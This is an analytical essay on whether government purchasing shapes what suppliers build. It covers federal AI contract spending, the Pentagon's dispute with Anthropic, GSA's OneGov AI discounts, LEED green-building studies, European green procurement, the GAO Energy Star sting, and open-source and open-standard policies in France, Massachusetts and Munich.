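Total US federal spending on AI also looks small beside the private market. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, or roughly $2.9 billion a year. That is about 0.1% of the $2.52 trillion the article cites as projected worldwide AI spending in 2026.

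That figure is too low, though it's hard to know by how much. The worldwide total presumably includes a lot of spending on chips and data centres, and the search missed AI inside contracts that don't mention it. The journalist Jack Poulson points out that many Pentagon AI awards also take a legal form exempt from disclosure on the main public spending website. Even if the true amount were ten times larger, it would be only about 1%.

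The Department of Defense accounts for 98.9% of the $91.8 billion that these contracts would total if agencies used every option. All the other agencies together account for about $1.1 billion. The agencies whose decisions on benefits or health care most need outside scrutiny are therefore among the smaller customers.

European governments don't appear to be much larger buyers. *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* (Sinha, 2025) puts the European Commission's commitment to AI at €1.3 billion between 2025 and 2027.

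### What happened when one large buyer used its weight

A government can affect a vendor's sales to other customers as well as its own purchases, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted that vendors permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wouldn't drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), the designation required defence contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work.

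Anthropic's executives expected to lose more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Defense Department contracts. Its finance chief said it could also lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other firms that depend on the department, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. The finance chief's estimate of the total loss in 2026, quoted in court and reported by S&P Global, ranged from hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, so the indirect loss might have been ten times the direct one. Anthropic had reason to stress the harm because it was asking a court for relief, but the government can also put pressure on a vendor through government contractors. The federal government committed about $793 billion to contracts of all kinds in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A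 Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). If it tells those contractors which AI they may use, it has far more influence than its own AI budget gives it.

In the model, a vendor that refuses a demand loses only the sale. Anthropic refused even though it lost more than that. It had principles at stake, but refusing also had some commercial value. Tillipman notes that a user boycott of OpenAI, which had signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. The Pentagon could also accept the refusal because it had other suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced contracts with seven technology firms in May 2026.

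Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. That seems right, but a buyer's power only helps openness if the buyer wants openness, and the Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions on use, not for better records or published weights.

### The one-dollar deals

Civilian agencies have mostly used their buying power to get low prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA) arranged for federal agencies to use ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude for $1 per agency for a year, and Google's Gemini for $0.47 (Bell, 2025, *GSA's $1 or Less AI Deals*). The deals were part of OneGov, a programme through which the GSA negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people,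 according to a GSA official cited in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026).

These prices distort the vendor's choices. A buyer that pays $1 can't threaten to withhold payment, so P consists almost entirely of the vendor's hopes for later sales. Near-free offers can also swamp other criteria. If a $1 bid entered a competition scored by Washington, DC's formula, it would earn all 25 points for price, while a rival that charged $10,000 would earn 0.0025. The rival could be perfectly interoperable and still have little chance. (One smaller AI platform provider, Ask Sage, did file a formal protest in August 2025.)

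Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the government has already lost its leverage because of the discounts. At a George Mason University webinar reported by FedScoop, she said the deals may not technically lock agencies into a product, but most people stay with a tool because moving their work is such a nuisance. She thought agencies had to secure good terms before the promotion ended, because "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." The government's earlier move to cloud computing supports her view. Batycka's *Three Times the US Government Already Failed at Tech* summarises ProPublica reporting, which found that free or cheap technology deals eventually locked agencies in, and one cloud product became too embedded for security reviewers to refuse.

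Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, argues the opposite. She says that when each agency buys separately, the government pays more and gets different terms and conditions, so it loses leverage. She credits OneGov with saving $1.6 billion. Both could be right, because pooling purchases gives the government power before it adopts a product, and depending on the product takes some of that power away afterwards.

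The first renewals went better on price than Tillipman's warning might suggest. OpenAI's new deal, which runs through 2028, replaces its flat fee with charges based on use (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) lists a 50% discount, no minimum order and protection against other customers getting a better price. In October, Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its $0.47 deal again in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

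Agencies that use these tools heavily will still pay far more than $1, and the value of a discount depends on the list price. But three similar products were competing for the same users, which probably helped the GSA. The vendors evidently still wanted government customers, so the GSA still had bargaining power.

The GSA seems to have used its bargaining power mainly to get a lower price. The headline terms of the OpenAI deal also include training, general conditions to safeguard government data, and a requirement that OpenAI give the GSA figures on use and savings. Those figures would help an official check whether the deal saves money, but they wouldn't show whether ChatGPT gives correct answers about benefits.

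Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, explains that federal rules for buying commercial products treat the government as just another customer, albeit a large one. A vendor can choose whether to grant the government extra rights, so the rules are poorly suited to compelling disclosure of weights, training data or audit logs.

Without a minimum order, agencies don't have to pay for a tool they stop using, and they can leave more easily. But a vendor with no guaranteed sales has less reason to spend money on a feature that only agencies want. A buyer that needs a costly change may have to promise to buy a certain volume, on the condition that the vendor passes a test.

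### Buying together and buying early

Governments can have more influence than their share of revenue suggests if they ask together or ask early. In the model, asking together helps because the vendor pays K only once, however many buyers want the same thing. Fifty cities that each demand a slightly different export format might all be refused. If they all ask for the same format, they may get it without spending any more.

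Early demands reach vendors before products and standards have settled. Designing a chatbot to keep good logs is easier than adding logs to one that thousands of customers already use, so K is lower at the start. An early requirement can also determine which of several competing standards everyone adopts. Simcoe and Toffel studied green building when one certificate was just becoming the dominant standard, and they thought this timing was one reason to expect an effect.

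Simcoe and Toffel also urged caution about applying their findings where the government buys little, the change brings few direct benefits, and standards are already mature. Mature standards are not a concern for AI, since methods for auditing it are still young. The government's small share of purchases is. Governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, according to a figure they cite, but for only one or two per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Whether a change brings direct benefits depends on what customers demand. Most companies would like better logs, but fewer have a use for a vendor's training data.

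Simcoe and Toffel also mention that suppliers who would have gone further may settle just above a sharp threshold. A minimum standard for logs could become the standard that everyone offers. Buyers could reduce this risk by giving extra points to vendors that exceed the minimum, as long as the points are worth more than a modest price cut.

Pooling can also go wrong if buyers combine their purchases into one huge contract. Sinha argues that large, tightly defined public technology projects leave only a handful of eligible vendors, who then set the agenda. Sinha says vendors of digital identity systems promoted designs that opened up access to people's data, although designs that protect privacy could have met the same public aims. Cities can avoid some of this by sharing the wording of a requirement and its test, while each chooses its own vendor. A small chatbot company could then build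 the required feature once and sell it to all of them.

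## Did green purchasing change what suppliers built?

Governments have long tried to buy greener paper, paint, electricity and buildings, partly hoping that suppliers would then sell greener products to everyone. Researchers have measured the effects of green purchasing more carefully than those of any comparable AI policy. They found a clear spillover in Californian construction and very little effect in Swedish cleaning services. Investigators testing an American energy-efficiency label were able to obtain it for a petrol-powered alarm clock.

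### Green buildings in California

LEED (Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design) is a building certification scheme that the US Green Building Council, a non-profit organisation, has run since 1998. A developer registers a project early on and collects points for its design and environmental performance. The finished building can reach one of four levels: certified, silver, gold or platinum. By 2008, 40 Californian cities had some kind of green building policy, and most of these set rules for the city's own new buildings. Irvine, for example, decided in 2005 to require LEED certification for new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet.

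Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in such cities also adopted LEED voluntarily, so they excluded seven cities whose policies bound private developers. A simple comparison with the rest of California would have been misleading because the cities with policies were bigger, richer and greener. For example, the Toyota Prius made up 0.93% of their cars, against 0.53% elsewhere.

Simcoe and Toffel therefore sorted cities into cells by population and Prius share, and kept only the cells that contained cities both with and without a policy. This left 26 cities with a policy and 180 without. California's four largest cities dropped out because no other city resembled them closely enough. They then weighted the cities without a policy, so that in a cell with two policy cities and ten others, each of the ten would count for 2/10. The two groups were also similar in income, education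 and votes on environmental measures, which Simcoe and Toffel had not used for this match.

With these cities they estimated:

private LEED registrations = α + β × (years since policy) + γ × (other city characteristics) + error

Each year with a policy was associated with about two more private registrations (β = 2.1). The matched cities averaged 7.4 in total over the eight years from 2001 to 2008, and Simcoe and Toffel describe the effect as a 30% increase. (NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* (2013), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in the cities with policies.) The policies also added about 0.56 public registrations a year, so there were almost four extra private projects for every extra public one.

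A city that favours green buildings might also approve their permits faster, which could explain the result without any spillover. Neighbouring cities provide a check, because a policy city's officials can't issue permits there. Simcoe and Toffel matched 80 neighbouring cities, which had no policy of their own, with 291 others. Private registrations also grew in the neighbouring cities, by about 12% relative to the average.

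They also followed each city from year to year:

registrations in a city in a year = city effect + year effect + β × (years since policy) + γ × (new construction) + error

The city effect removes anything about a city that stays the same, such as a long-standing taste for green buildings. The year effect removes trends that all the cities share. Here β measures how much the gap between cities with and without a policy widens each year.

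| Estimate | Cities with a policy | Neighbours of those cities |
|---|---|---|
| Extra private registrations per year | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Extra accredited professionals per year | 9.2 (weaker evidence) | 0.7 |
| Yearly widening of the gap in private registrations | 1.1 (could be chance) | 0.05 |
| Yearly widening of the gap in accredited professionals | 3.6 (could be chance) | 0.24 |

LEED-accredited professionals are architects, contractors and others who have passed an exam on LEED. Relative to the average, their numbers grew by about 22% in cities with a policy and 10% in neighbouring cities.

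The year-by-year estimates are clearer for the neighbouring cities because there are more of them. But the number of professionals in those cities was already growing unusually fast before the policies took effect. Simcoe and Toffel suggest that public debate about the policies gave people advance notice. That is plausible, but it is also plausible that whole regions were moving toward green building anyway. The study provides good evidence that the policies spread LEED, but how much they did so remains very uncertain.

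### Why private developers followed

The policies may have worked partly by making developers aware of LEED, but Simcoe and Toffel found only limited evidence of this. If awareness was the reason, the policies should have had the most effect where people already wanted green buildings and only needed to learn about the standard. But the response was mostly no stronger in cities with more Priuses, more graduates or more votes for environmental measures. The exception was that cities with many Priuses did respond more when Simcoe and Toffel counted registrations per new building.

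Another possibility is that the city's demand made green building cheaper, because suppliers could spread their costs over more work or faced new competitors. This effect should have been largest in small cities, where there is less competition. Simcoe and Toffel ran six tests of whether the growth in accredited professionals depended on the size of the market. Five showed no clear relationship, and the sixth showed a larger effect in bigger markets.

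They favour a third explanation, coordination, in which architects and developers were waiting for each other to take up LEED and the city's own buildings broke the deadlock. This requires that more accredited professionals lead to more green buildings, and vice versa. Because the two rise together, a correlation alone can't show which causes which.

Simcoe and Toffel used instrumental variables to deal with this. The method needs something that affects one side directly and the other only through the first. For the supply of professionals, they used the number of cities with green policies 25 to 50 miles away. Architects and contractors often work at that distance, so a policy there can add to the local stock of experts, but it should not otherwise matter to a local developer. They estimated that having about 2.7 times as many professionals within 25 miles (an increase of one log point)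 led to 0.56 more private registrations in a city by 2008. To estimate the effect of registrations on the number of professionals, they used the amount of new construction, allowing for the city's population. They estimated that each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals.

A deadlock requires both effects to be positive, and they are, but this doesn't prove that there was one. The argument also assumes that individual developers don't work in cities 40 miles apart. If they do, a developer that learns about LEED in one city could bring it to another without architects' help. Coordination still fits the evidence better than the alternatives.

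Neither side had to risk much, which helped. The exam cost about $350 in 2004, and one website recommended a preparatory course and 20 hours of study. For a typical project, the extra design work and paperwork cost roughly $30,000, plus the cost of any more expensive materials, and studies found that certified buildings earned 3% to 5% more in rent. In the four-choice model, K was low and X may have been negative.

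Simcoe and Toffel warn that their findings may not carry over to markets with a small government share, few direct benefits or a mature standard, since LEED had none of these disadvantages. They also can't say whether the cities chose the right standard. The policies may have locked developers into LEED at the expense of its main rival, the federal Energy Star label, or everyone may already have been converging on LEED.

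### Germany, Norway, Sweden and China

The spread of LEED shows that developers adopted a standard, but not that any supplier came up with a better product. Krieger and Zipperer (2022), in *Does green public procurement trigger environmental innovations?*, examined that question more directly, using a survey in which German firms reported the innovations they had introduced. They linked the answers of 6,373 firms to a European database of public contracts and checked the award criteria of the 4,764 contracts these firms had won. Only 242, won by 94 firms, had an environmental criterion such as energy use or emissions.

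Winning a green contract in the previous three years raised the probability that a firm had introduced a greener product by 20 percentage points. Across all firms, 35% had introduced one. Firms that later won green contracts had not been more innovative beforehand, so buyers don't seem to have simply picked firms that were already innovating. Ordinary public contracts had no such effect. Green contracts showed no clear effect on production processes, perhaps because buyers' criteria mostly concern the product.

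This is encouraging, but the estimate is rough. Only about 36 of the 7,224 observations (0.5%) involved a recent green contract, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 38 percentage points. The estimated effect was 25 points for firms with fewer than 250 employees and a statistically unclear 11 points for larger ones. Krieger and Zipperer think small firms depend more on each contract. That makes sense, but the gap between the two figures could easily be chance. The survey also counts a product as new if it is new to the firm, even if competitors already sell it. An earlier paper, *Green Public Procurement and the Innovation Activities of Firms* (Zipperer 2019), found no conclusive evidence of an effect on environmental innovation.

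A Norwegian ferry contract described by Krieger and Zipperer shows how green purchasing can change what suppliers build when it goes well. In 2010 the transport ministry held a competition for a ten-year concession to run a car ferry. The ferry had to be at least 15% to 20% more energy-efficient than the existing diesel one. Price counted for 60% of the score, energy use and emissions for 34%, and innovation for 6%. The ministry thus used a requirement to rule out the existing technology and award criteria to reward bidders for going further. The contract led to the world's first large all-electric ferry, and by 2018 the ferry's builder had received 53 more orders for the same type.

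Swedish cleaning contracts produced much weaker results. In *Using public procurement to implement environmental policy*, Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues (2015) studied 337 tenders for the regular cleaning of public premises in 2009 and 2010 to see whether green criteria affected which firms took part, since a supplier that finds a criterion too costly can choose not to bid. They found "at best only a weak effect" on supplier behaviour, among both small and large firms, but criteria on chemicals and environmental management systems made bids more likely to be disqualified.

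A later study, *Market Response to Environmental Policy Via Public Procurement* (Drake, Lundberg and Lundberg, 2023), compared cleaning tenders under two sets of rules, the second more environmentally ambitious. Environmental criteria still didn't seem to influence bids as an effective policy would require. Competition fell over time and bids rose, apparently in part because bidding had become more complicated.

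The Swedish and German studies differ partly because they measured different things. The number of firms that bid for a cleaning contract is a poor guide to which detergents the winner uses, so the Swedish researchers could have missed some real changes. But the criteria themselves may also have been too easy. In the theoretical paper *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2015) argue that a buyer has to require more than polluting firms' existing technology can deliver. Otherwise, the firms that already comply can win the contract without changing anything, while the others go on selling to private customers.

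The Swedish buyers were also poorly coordinated. Their tenders contained 28 different green criteria, several of which described the same thing in different words, while the Californian cities mostly named one standard. A report from the IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University, found that green purchasing has more impact when buyers work together and combine it with labels and discussions with industry. Sweden has had some success with food, where labels are common. Krieger and Zipperer cite a study by Lindström and colleagues, who found that public purchases of organic food increased organic farmland.

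They also cite Chinese research by Ma and colleagues, who linked demand from public buyers to furniture makers' adoption of environmental certificates. Support from top managers was an important part of the link. A certified company may have made its factory cleaner or only improved its paperwork, so this is stronger evidence about certification than about changes to the furniture itself.

### Cheap points and sharp thresholds

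LEED certificates can also be misleading, because some points are much cheaper than others. Simcoe and Toffel note that a developer can earn points by installing bike racks or by cleaning up contaminated land, which costs far more. Suppose a developer that only wants the label needs four more points, and can get them from small items at $5,000 a point or from better insulation and heating at $50,000 a point. It will spend $20,000 on the small items and get the same plaque as a developer that spent $200,000 on insulation and heating, but its tenants will have higher heating bills.

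Another problem is that the levels may cause scores to cluster just above the required minimum. Suppose a city requires silver, which starts at 50 points, and gold starts at 60. A developer with 47 points has a strong reason to find three more, but one with 56 gets no credit for the last six and might as well save the money. Simcoe and Toffel didn't test for this clustering in their data.

Clustering at the qualifying score can make the total result worse even while more suppliers qualify. Without a rule, five developers might score 70 and another five 40, for a total of 550 points. If a rule requires 50 points and all ten developers score exactly that, twice as many buildings qualify but the total falls to 500. LEED's higher levels reduce this risk because developers can advertise a building as gold or platinum, a reward that a pass-or-fail rule doesn't offer.

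There is some indirect evidence that rigid standards can hold innovation back. *The effects of public procurement requirements and voluntary standards* (Krieger and Rainville, 2025) uses survey data from 5,127 German firms. Procurement requirements and voluntary standards each made firms more likely to introduce products with a large environmental benefit, but each weakened the other's effect when they occurred together. Krieger and Rainville think this is probably because buyers treat standards as rigid thresholds rather than as flexible benchmarks.

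### How much energy did the buildings save?

A LEED registration only declares that the developer intends to seek certification. In Simcoe and Toffel's data, certification came two to three years later on average. They believe few registered projects failed to get certification, but they didn't measure how the buildings performed in use.

The energy savings are uncertain, in part because LEED emphasises design features over actual consumption. Simcoe and Toffel cite an engineering study of 121 certified buildings that estimated they used 25% to 30% less energy than the national average for comparable buildings. But the owners had volunteered their data, and those with high energy bills had little reason to do so. Developers that seek certification might also have built efficient buildings without it. Other observers have pointed to certified buildings that don't save energy. The Californian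 policies probably saved some energy, but we can't tell how much from the number of registrations.

The German evidence has a similar weakness. Krieger and Zipperer found that green contracts mainly led to products with a significant environmental benefit, but the firms rated the benefit themselves, and few are likely to rate the benefit of their own new product as insignificant.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

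Energy Star should be less open to this criticism than LEED, because for most products the label depends on energy use. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Energy ran the programme together. Federal agencies generally have to buy products with the label or an equivalent federal designation, which makes the label valuable to manufacturers. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began testing how easily a manufacturer could get the label with made-up figures.

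According to GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four companies and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks and could download the label before they had any approved products. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products with energy figures that met the criteria. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

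A computer monitor won approval in 30 minutes. A dehumidifier that was supposedly 20% more efficient than any approved rival prompted officials to ask by email whether the figure was correct, and they accepted the reply that it was. On its maker's website, a room air cleaner was visibly a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. The petrol-powered alarm clock was the size of a small generator, and the application called it "sleek, durable, easy on your electric bill, and surprisingly quiet". It went through an automated system. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures were plausible. (Real companies, meanwhile, contacted two of the fake ones to ask about buying their products.)

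Most of the programme relied on self-attestation. Only four of the 20 products needed outside verification, and the requirement worked only when officials followed it up. They rejected a ventilating fan after contacting the trade body that had supposedly tested it and learning that no such test had taken place. A similar check led them to reject a light bulb. The air cleaner's application required a file number from a safety laboratory, but officials approved it after the investigators left the space blank and said by email that the product met the standard. The fourth product, decorative lights with test results from an invented laboratory, was still awaiting a decision.

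Some of the forms warned that false statements were a crime, but they cited the wrong part of the US Code. The mistake makes little difference when the company is fictitious, but it suggests that nobody had used the threat much.

GAO's test shows how easy it was to cheat, but not how many real manufacturers did. It also didn't cover the checks on products already in shops. Officials tested some high-volume products, and manufacturers tested their competitors' appliances and reported violations. These checks had some effect. After complaints from competitors, LG agreed with the Department of Energy on how to test certain refrigerators, and the department later ordered it to remove the label from some of them, although the two sides were still arguing in court about the test methods. Haier agreed to repair freezers for free after an investigation into four models that might have used more energy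 than it had reported. Competitors would find it much harder to check the logs behind a city's chatbot than to buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use.

In December 2009, while GAO's test was under way, the EPA published a plan for stricter screening, under which approved laboratories would test products in most categories before certification. After GAO's report came out, the programme began revamping its standards and certification process, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed tests from a recognised laboratory and approval from an outside certification body before they can use the label.

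It is harder to say whether the reform worked. The test gives some reason for optimism, since the only two products that officials rejected were the ones they had checked with an outside body. A fake product like the alarm clock would also be difficult to send to a laboratory. But GAO mentions earlier findings that real manufacturers may use computer controls to manipulate the results of energy tests, which a laboratory following the standard procedure could miss. To measure the reform's effect, someone would have to buy a random sample of labelled products and meter them in ordinary homes.

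## Did government preferences for open software change the market?

Governments have often told their agencies to prefer open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use, change and share. Linåker and Muto (2025), in *Advancing Digital Government*, cite a count of 669 open-source policies around the world. Other governments have asked for open standards, which any firm can build into its own products. These policies have had mixed results. A French policy may have drawn more programmers into open-source work, though the best-known estimate of its effect is much less certain than presented. Massachusetts pushed Microsoft into standardising a document format, but not the format the state had asked for. Under another policy, US federal agencies bought network software that many of them never used.

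### France's circular of 2012

In a September 2012 circular, the French prime minister, Jean-Marc Ayrault, told ministries to review open-source alternatives whenever they developed or substantially revised an application, and to put 5% to 10% of the licence fees they avoided into open-source work, according to Interoperable Europe's *Issues in open source procurement in the European public sector II* (2012).

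In *Government Technology Policy, Social Value, and National Competitiveness*, Nagle (2019) examined whether people in France wrote more open-source software afterwards. He counted contributions from January 2009 to September 2016 to GitHub, the main website for publishing open-source code. A contribution is one saved change, often a single line. The counts leave out the users who give no location, about half of the total.

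Nagle used two methods. Difference-in-differences compares the change in France with the change elsewhere, in this case in 20 other countries that belong to both the EU and the OECD:

effect = (France after − France before) − (others after − others before)

The synthetic-control method compares France with a "synthetic France", a weighted average of the other countries, with weights chosen to match France closely before the circular. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Before the circular, France averaged 20,656 contributions a month and synthetic France averaged 20,659. Afterwards, France was ahead in most months, and the gap widened.

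With a full set of controls for things like income, education and internet access, Nagle's lowest estimate is 599,000 extra contributions a year. American programmers would have charged about $20 million a year to write that much code, at one line per contribution. Nagle also estimated wider effects on the French economy:

| Outcome | Estimated change per year | French total in 2012 | Change as a share |
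|---|---|---|---|
| New IT start-ups | 23 to 42 more | 229 | 9% to 18% |
| Applications for US software patents | 14 to 42 fewer | 266 | 5% to 16% |
| People in IT jobs | 42,384 to 90,066 more | 642,000 | 6.6% to 14% |

Each share is one year's change as a percentage of the 2012 total, so the figures don't mean that start-ups grew by a further 18% every year. Nagle thinks patents fell because more programmers had absorbed open-source ideas about sharing. Economists disagree about whether software patents encourage or obstruct innovation, so it is unclear whether the fall was good for France.

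### How much of this was due to the circular?

Nagle's regressions count contributions and not percentages. This matters because GitHub was growing explosively everywhere, and France started from a higher base than most. The coefficients of the simplest regression, which has no controls, give the average number of contributions per month before and after the policy:

| | Before | After | Growth |
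|---|---|---|---|
| France | 20,500 | 164,700 | 8.0 times |
| Average of the 20 other countries | 6,000 | 52,900 | 8.9 times |
| Italy | 5,000 | 51,400 | 10.3 times |

France gained about 97,000 more contributions a month than the average country, and this regression counts the whole difference as the effect of the policy. But France started with more than three times as many contributions, so it would have gained more than three times as many by growing at the same rate as the others. In percentage terms, it grew slightly more slowly than they did. Nagle's controls cut the estimate to about 50,000 a month, but they don't account for larger countries adding more contributions as GitHub spreads.

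Italy is in the table because Nagle used it as a placebo test. Italy passed a similar law in August 2012, but its agencies largely ignored it. Nine months later, the working group responsible still hadn't explained how to compare the costs of open and proprietary software. Nagle found no clear effect in Italy and concluded that the French increase came from agencies following the policy. However, Italy's figure grew by a larger percentage than France's.

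The synthetic control largely avoids this problem because the artificial France starts at the same level as the real one. It is the best evidence that something unusual happened in France. It would be stronger if Nagle had repeated the analysis for each of the other countries, as if that country had adopted the policy, to see how often a gap that large appears by chance. The regressions also understate their margins of error. Only France had the policy, so they estimate uncertainty almost entirely from the other 20 countries and miss shocks specific to France.

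The figures for jobs and start-ups are even less reliable. Nagle estimated that the circular brought in at least 883 new contributors a year, then multiplied this by the estimated link between new contributors and each outcome. For jobs, that link is 48 to 102 IT workers per new contributor. Nagle argues that GitHub captures only a fraction of the people who took up open-source work. A simpler explanation is that countries with large technology sectors have more contributors, IT workers and start-ups. Nagle also reports that the share of business sites using open-source software rose by 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points a year, but the direct comparison with other countries shows a small fall that could be due to chance.

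Other developments in France could have produced start-ups and programmers without the circular. When it came out, the open-source sector already had 30,000 jobs and was growing by about 30% a year, according to the trade association quoted in *Circulaire du Premier ministre sur l'usage des logiciels libres dans l'Administration* (Fermigier, 2012). Over the next year or so, the state set up a public investment bank and launched a campaign for start-ups called La French Tech, and the billionaire Xavier Niel opened a free programming school in Paris. IPA (2025), a Japanese government agency, found that governments in Britain and Japan also published more open-source software around 2012.

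The timing of the contributions also casts doubt on whether public contracts drove the increase. More than half of the extra contributions came in the evening, at night or at weekends, roughly the usual share. If contracts had been the cause, contributions during office hours should have grown faster than the rest. Nagle takes the timing as a sign that hobbyists responded as well as paid staff.

### Did French ministries follow it?

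The government said the circular was meant to make ministries consider open-source software on equal terms, not to make them use more of it. It gave this answer when the deputy Isabelle Attard asked about results (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 27662*, 2013), and repeated it in 2015 and 2016. A ministry could therefore comply by considering an open product and buying a proprietary one. Nagle describes a stronger measure, a law that required agencies to favour open-source software.

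According to the 2015 reply, the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 57074*, nine in ten workstations had an open-source operating system, office suite or browser. That figure is less impressive than it first appears, because a computer with Windows and Microsoft Office would count if it also had the Firefox browser. About two thirds of servers ran an open-source operating system, though the share varied by ministry from a fifth to nine tenths. About a third of databases were open source.

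The reply gives no earlier figures, so it can't show whether the circular made a difference. Some of the use was older than the circular. *Deux ministères français communiquent leur usage du libre* (Dordoigne, 2013) reported that the agriculture ministry had used the open-source suite OpenOffice since 2008.

The state's software spending fell from €308 million in 2011 to €219 million in 2012 and €207 million in 2013. The September 2012 circular came too late to explain most of that fall. Even if the €12 million drop in 2013 came entirely from avoided licence fees, and ministries put 10% of it into open-source work, they would have contributed only €1.2 million, a small part of the $20 million a year that Nagle attributes to the policy. Any larger effect must have come indirectly, through firms and individuals who expected more demand.

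Fourteen years later, nearly all state workstations have Microsoft software, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026). The main exception is the gendarmerie, a police force that began moving to open-source software in the early 2000s and now has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2% of its workstations. The interior ministry's local offices have 4,793 Office licences for 73,320 computers, while its headquarters has 3,578 for 4,700.

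The education ministry has done both things at once. It renewed its Microsoft licences in March 2025 for €75 million to €152 million over four years, to cover 800,000 workstations, according to another document from the Assemblée nationale. It also offers open-source video calls and file sharing to its 1.2 million staff, as witnesses told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale. (A new prime ministerial circular on digital purchasing, dated 5 February 2026, extends to AI.)

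### Massachusetts and the document format

In September 2005, Massachusetts's technology office told executive agencies to save their office documents in OpenDocument (ODF) or PDF starting in January 2007. ODF is a format for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and its specification is public, so any firm can write software that reads it. The state wanted its records to remain readable whatever happened to one company's product. Microsoft Office, which most state employees used, couldn't save files in ODF.

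Microsoft could have complied by adding ODF to Office, but it chose to seek recognition of its own new format, Office Open XML, as a standard. It submitted the format to the standards body Ecma International that November, and Ecma approved it in December 2006. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and a partner body rejected it in a first ballot in 2007 and approved it in 2008. Massachusetts added Ecma's version to its list of acceptable formats in August 2007, before ISO approved it, so agencies could comply by saving files in the default format of the newest version of Office.

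Few agencies had left Office in the meantime. Disability groups had objected that screen readers and similar tools worked well with Office but poorly with the open alternatives. (France had the same problem in 2013 and let some disabled officials keep their old office software until LibreOffice, the open-source successor to OpenOffice, met its accessibility rules.) State legislators questioned the policy's cost, and the chief information officer who had championed it resigned at the start of 2006. His successor looked for converters that would let staff save ODF files from Office, so that agencies could follow the rule without switching software.

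Microsoft's response was cleverer than the four in the vendor model because it changed what counted as open. The published specification ran to more than 6,000 pages, some of which described quirks of old versions of Office. ISO put such features into a "transitional" variant of the standard, which Office kept using by default.

The dispute did have some effect on the product. Competitors gained a specification they could use to write programs that read Microsoft's files, and in 2009 Microsoft added ODF to Office for customers everywhere. But by then European competition officials and several other governments were also pressing Microsoft on formats, so Massachusetts deserves only part of the credit.

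### The network protocols that agencies bought and didn't use

The US government had already tried a stricter rule for computer networks. In the 1980s, machines from different makers often couldn't exchange data, so ISO was developing a family of common protocols called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). In 1988 the government published a selection of them as the Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP. From August 1990, federal agencies that bought new network products of the kinds GOSIP covered had to ask for these protocols. They could apply for waivers and could also buy other protocols.

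Digital Equipment Corporation, IBM and other vendors built and sold the working OSI products the rule required, and the government's standards laboratory ran a programme to test them. But the vendors usually offered OSI alongside their existing protocols, and customers could choose which to run. Many agencies bought OSI software to satisfy the rule and then ran TCP/IP, the protocols behind today's internet. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

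TCP/IP had a long head start. It had run the Defense Department's research network since 1983, and universities got it at little or no cost with a popular version of the Unix operating system. OSI products were late, complicated and expensive. The government had also strengthened OSI's competitor, since the Defense Department paid for the development of TCP/IP and the National Science Foundation chose it for the network that linked American universities.

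A protocol is worth more to an agency when more of the people it deals with use it:

benefit = quality + v × number of contacts using it

Suppose an agency can reach 1,000 contacts over TCP/IP and 50 over OSI, and the value of reaching one more contact, v, is 1. OSI's other advantages would have to be worth 950 more than TCP/IP's for the agency to choose it. If a purchasing rule makes 500 of those contacts buy OSI software but they leave it switched off, the agency can still reach only 50 contacts over OSI. This is why GOSIP didn't produce the kind of coordination that helped green building in California, where architects and contractors had to do actual work on the cities' own buildings.

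### Munich and Schleswig-Holstein

In 2003 Munich's city council decided to replace Windows with Linux, an open-source operating system, on about 14,000 computers. Linåker and Muto cite research that found the council's main motive was independence from vendors, including control over upgrades. By the end of 2013 the city had moved most of its computers to Linux, and officials claimed savings of more than €10 million.

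But other public bodies hadn't followed. In 2012 the project's leader, Peter Hofmann, told a committee of the German parliament that his staff regularly had to contact other administrations about documents in proprietary formats. Interoperable Europe reported that some officials had to use Microsoft Office to deal with those bodies. Hofmann wanted a national policy favouring ODF, so that the city could cite the law and send such documents back.

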